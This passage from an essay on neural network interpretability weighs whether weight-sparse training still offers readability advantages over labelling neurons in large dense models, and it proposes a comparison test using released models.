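Together, these results weaken the case for weight-sparse training. One aim of such training is to have single neurons represent concepts, and if Cammarata is even roughly right, large dense models already do much of this without it. Cammarata also claims that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. Dense models would then become more legible with scale too, without the extra compute that sparse training requires. The sparse models' own legibility is also limited, since only about 15% of the nonzero weights tested in one of OpenAI's had a reliable short rule.

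But knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how the neurons produce an answer. A neuron in the 21st layer of Llama 3.1 8B can receive signals from 286,720 earlier neurons. If each added or subtracted just 0.01 at random, the total would typically be about 5 in magnitude, far more than a single strong input of 1. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a reader would still have to find out which inputs matter, and those can change from one text to the next.

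In Turner, Wu and Batson's one-layer model, both ends of every connection are known tokens, yet even the strongest connection can be spurious. Weight sparsity gives a short, exact list of connections, such as the 41 edges around the string-closing circuit. Labelling a dense model, however thoroughly, does not produce such a list.

The new results therefore weaken the case for sparse training as a way to get neurons with clear meanings much more than as a way to study complete mechanisms. It is hard to say how much more, because no published study appears to measure the new dense readings and sparse circuits on the same scale. OpenAI measured its 16-fold gap in circuit size on small models of Python code, using its own pruning method. Arora and colleagues count neurons in Llama and leave out attention, while Cammarata counts poles that seem to have one theme.

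OpenAI's released models would allow a fairer test. An AI reader could label the neurons in a sparse model and in a dense one with the same loss, then predict each neuron's activation from as few of its labelled inputs as possible. If the dense model needed only slightly more inputs for the same accuracy, there would be little reason to train with sparse weights. If it needed thousands, good labels alone would not be enough to make it readable.
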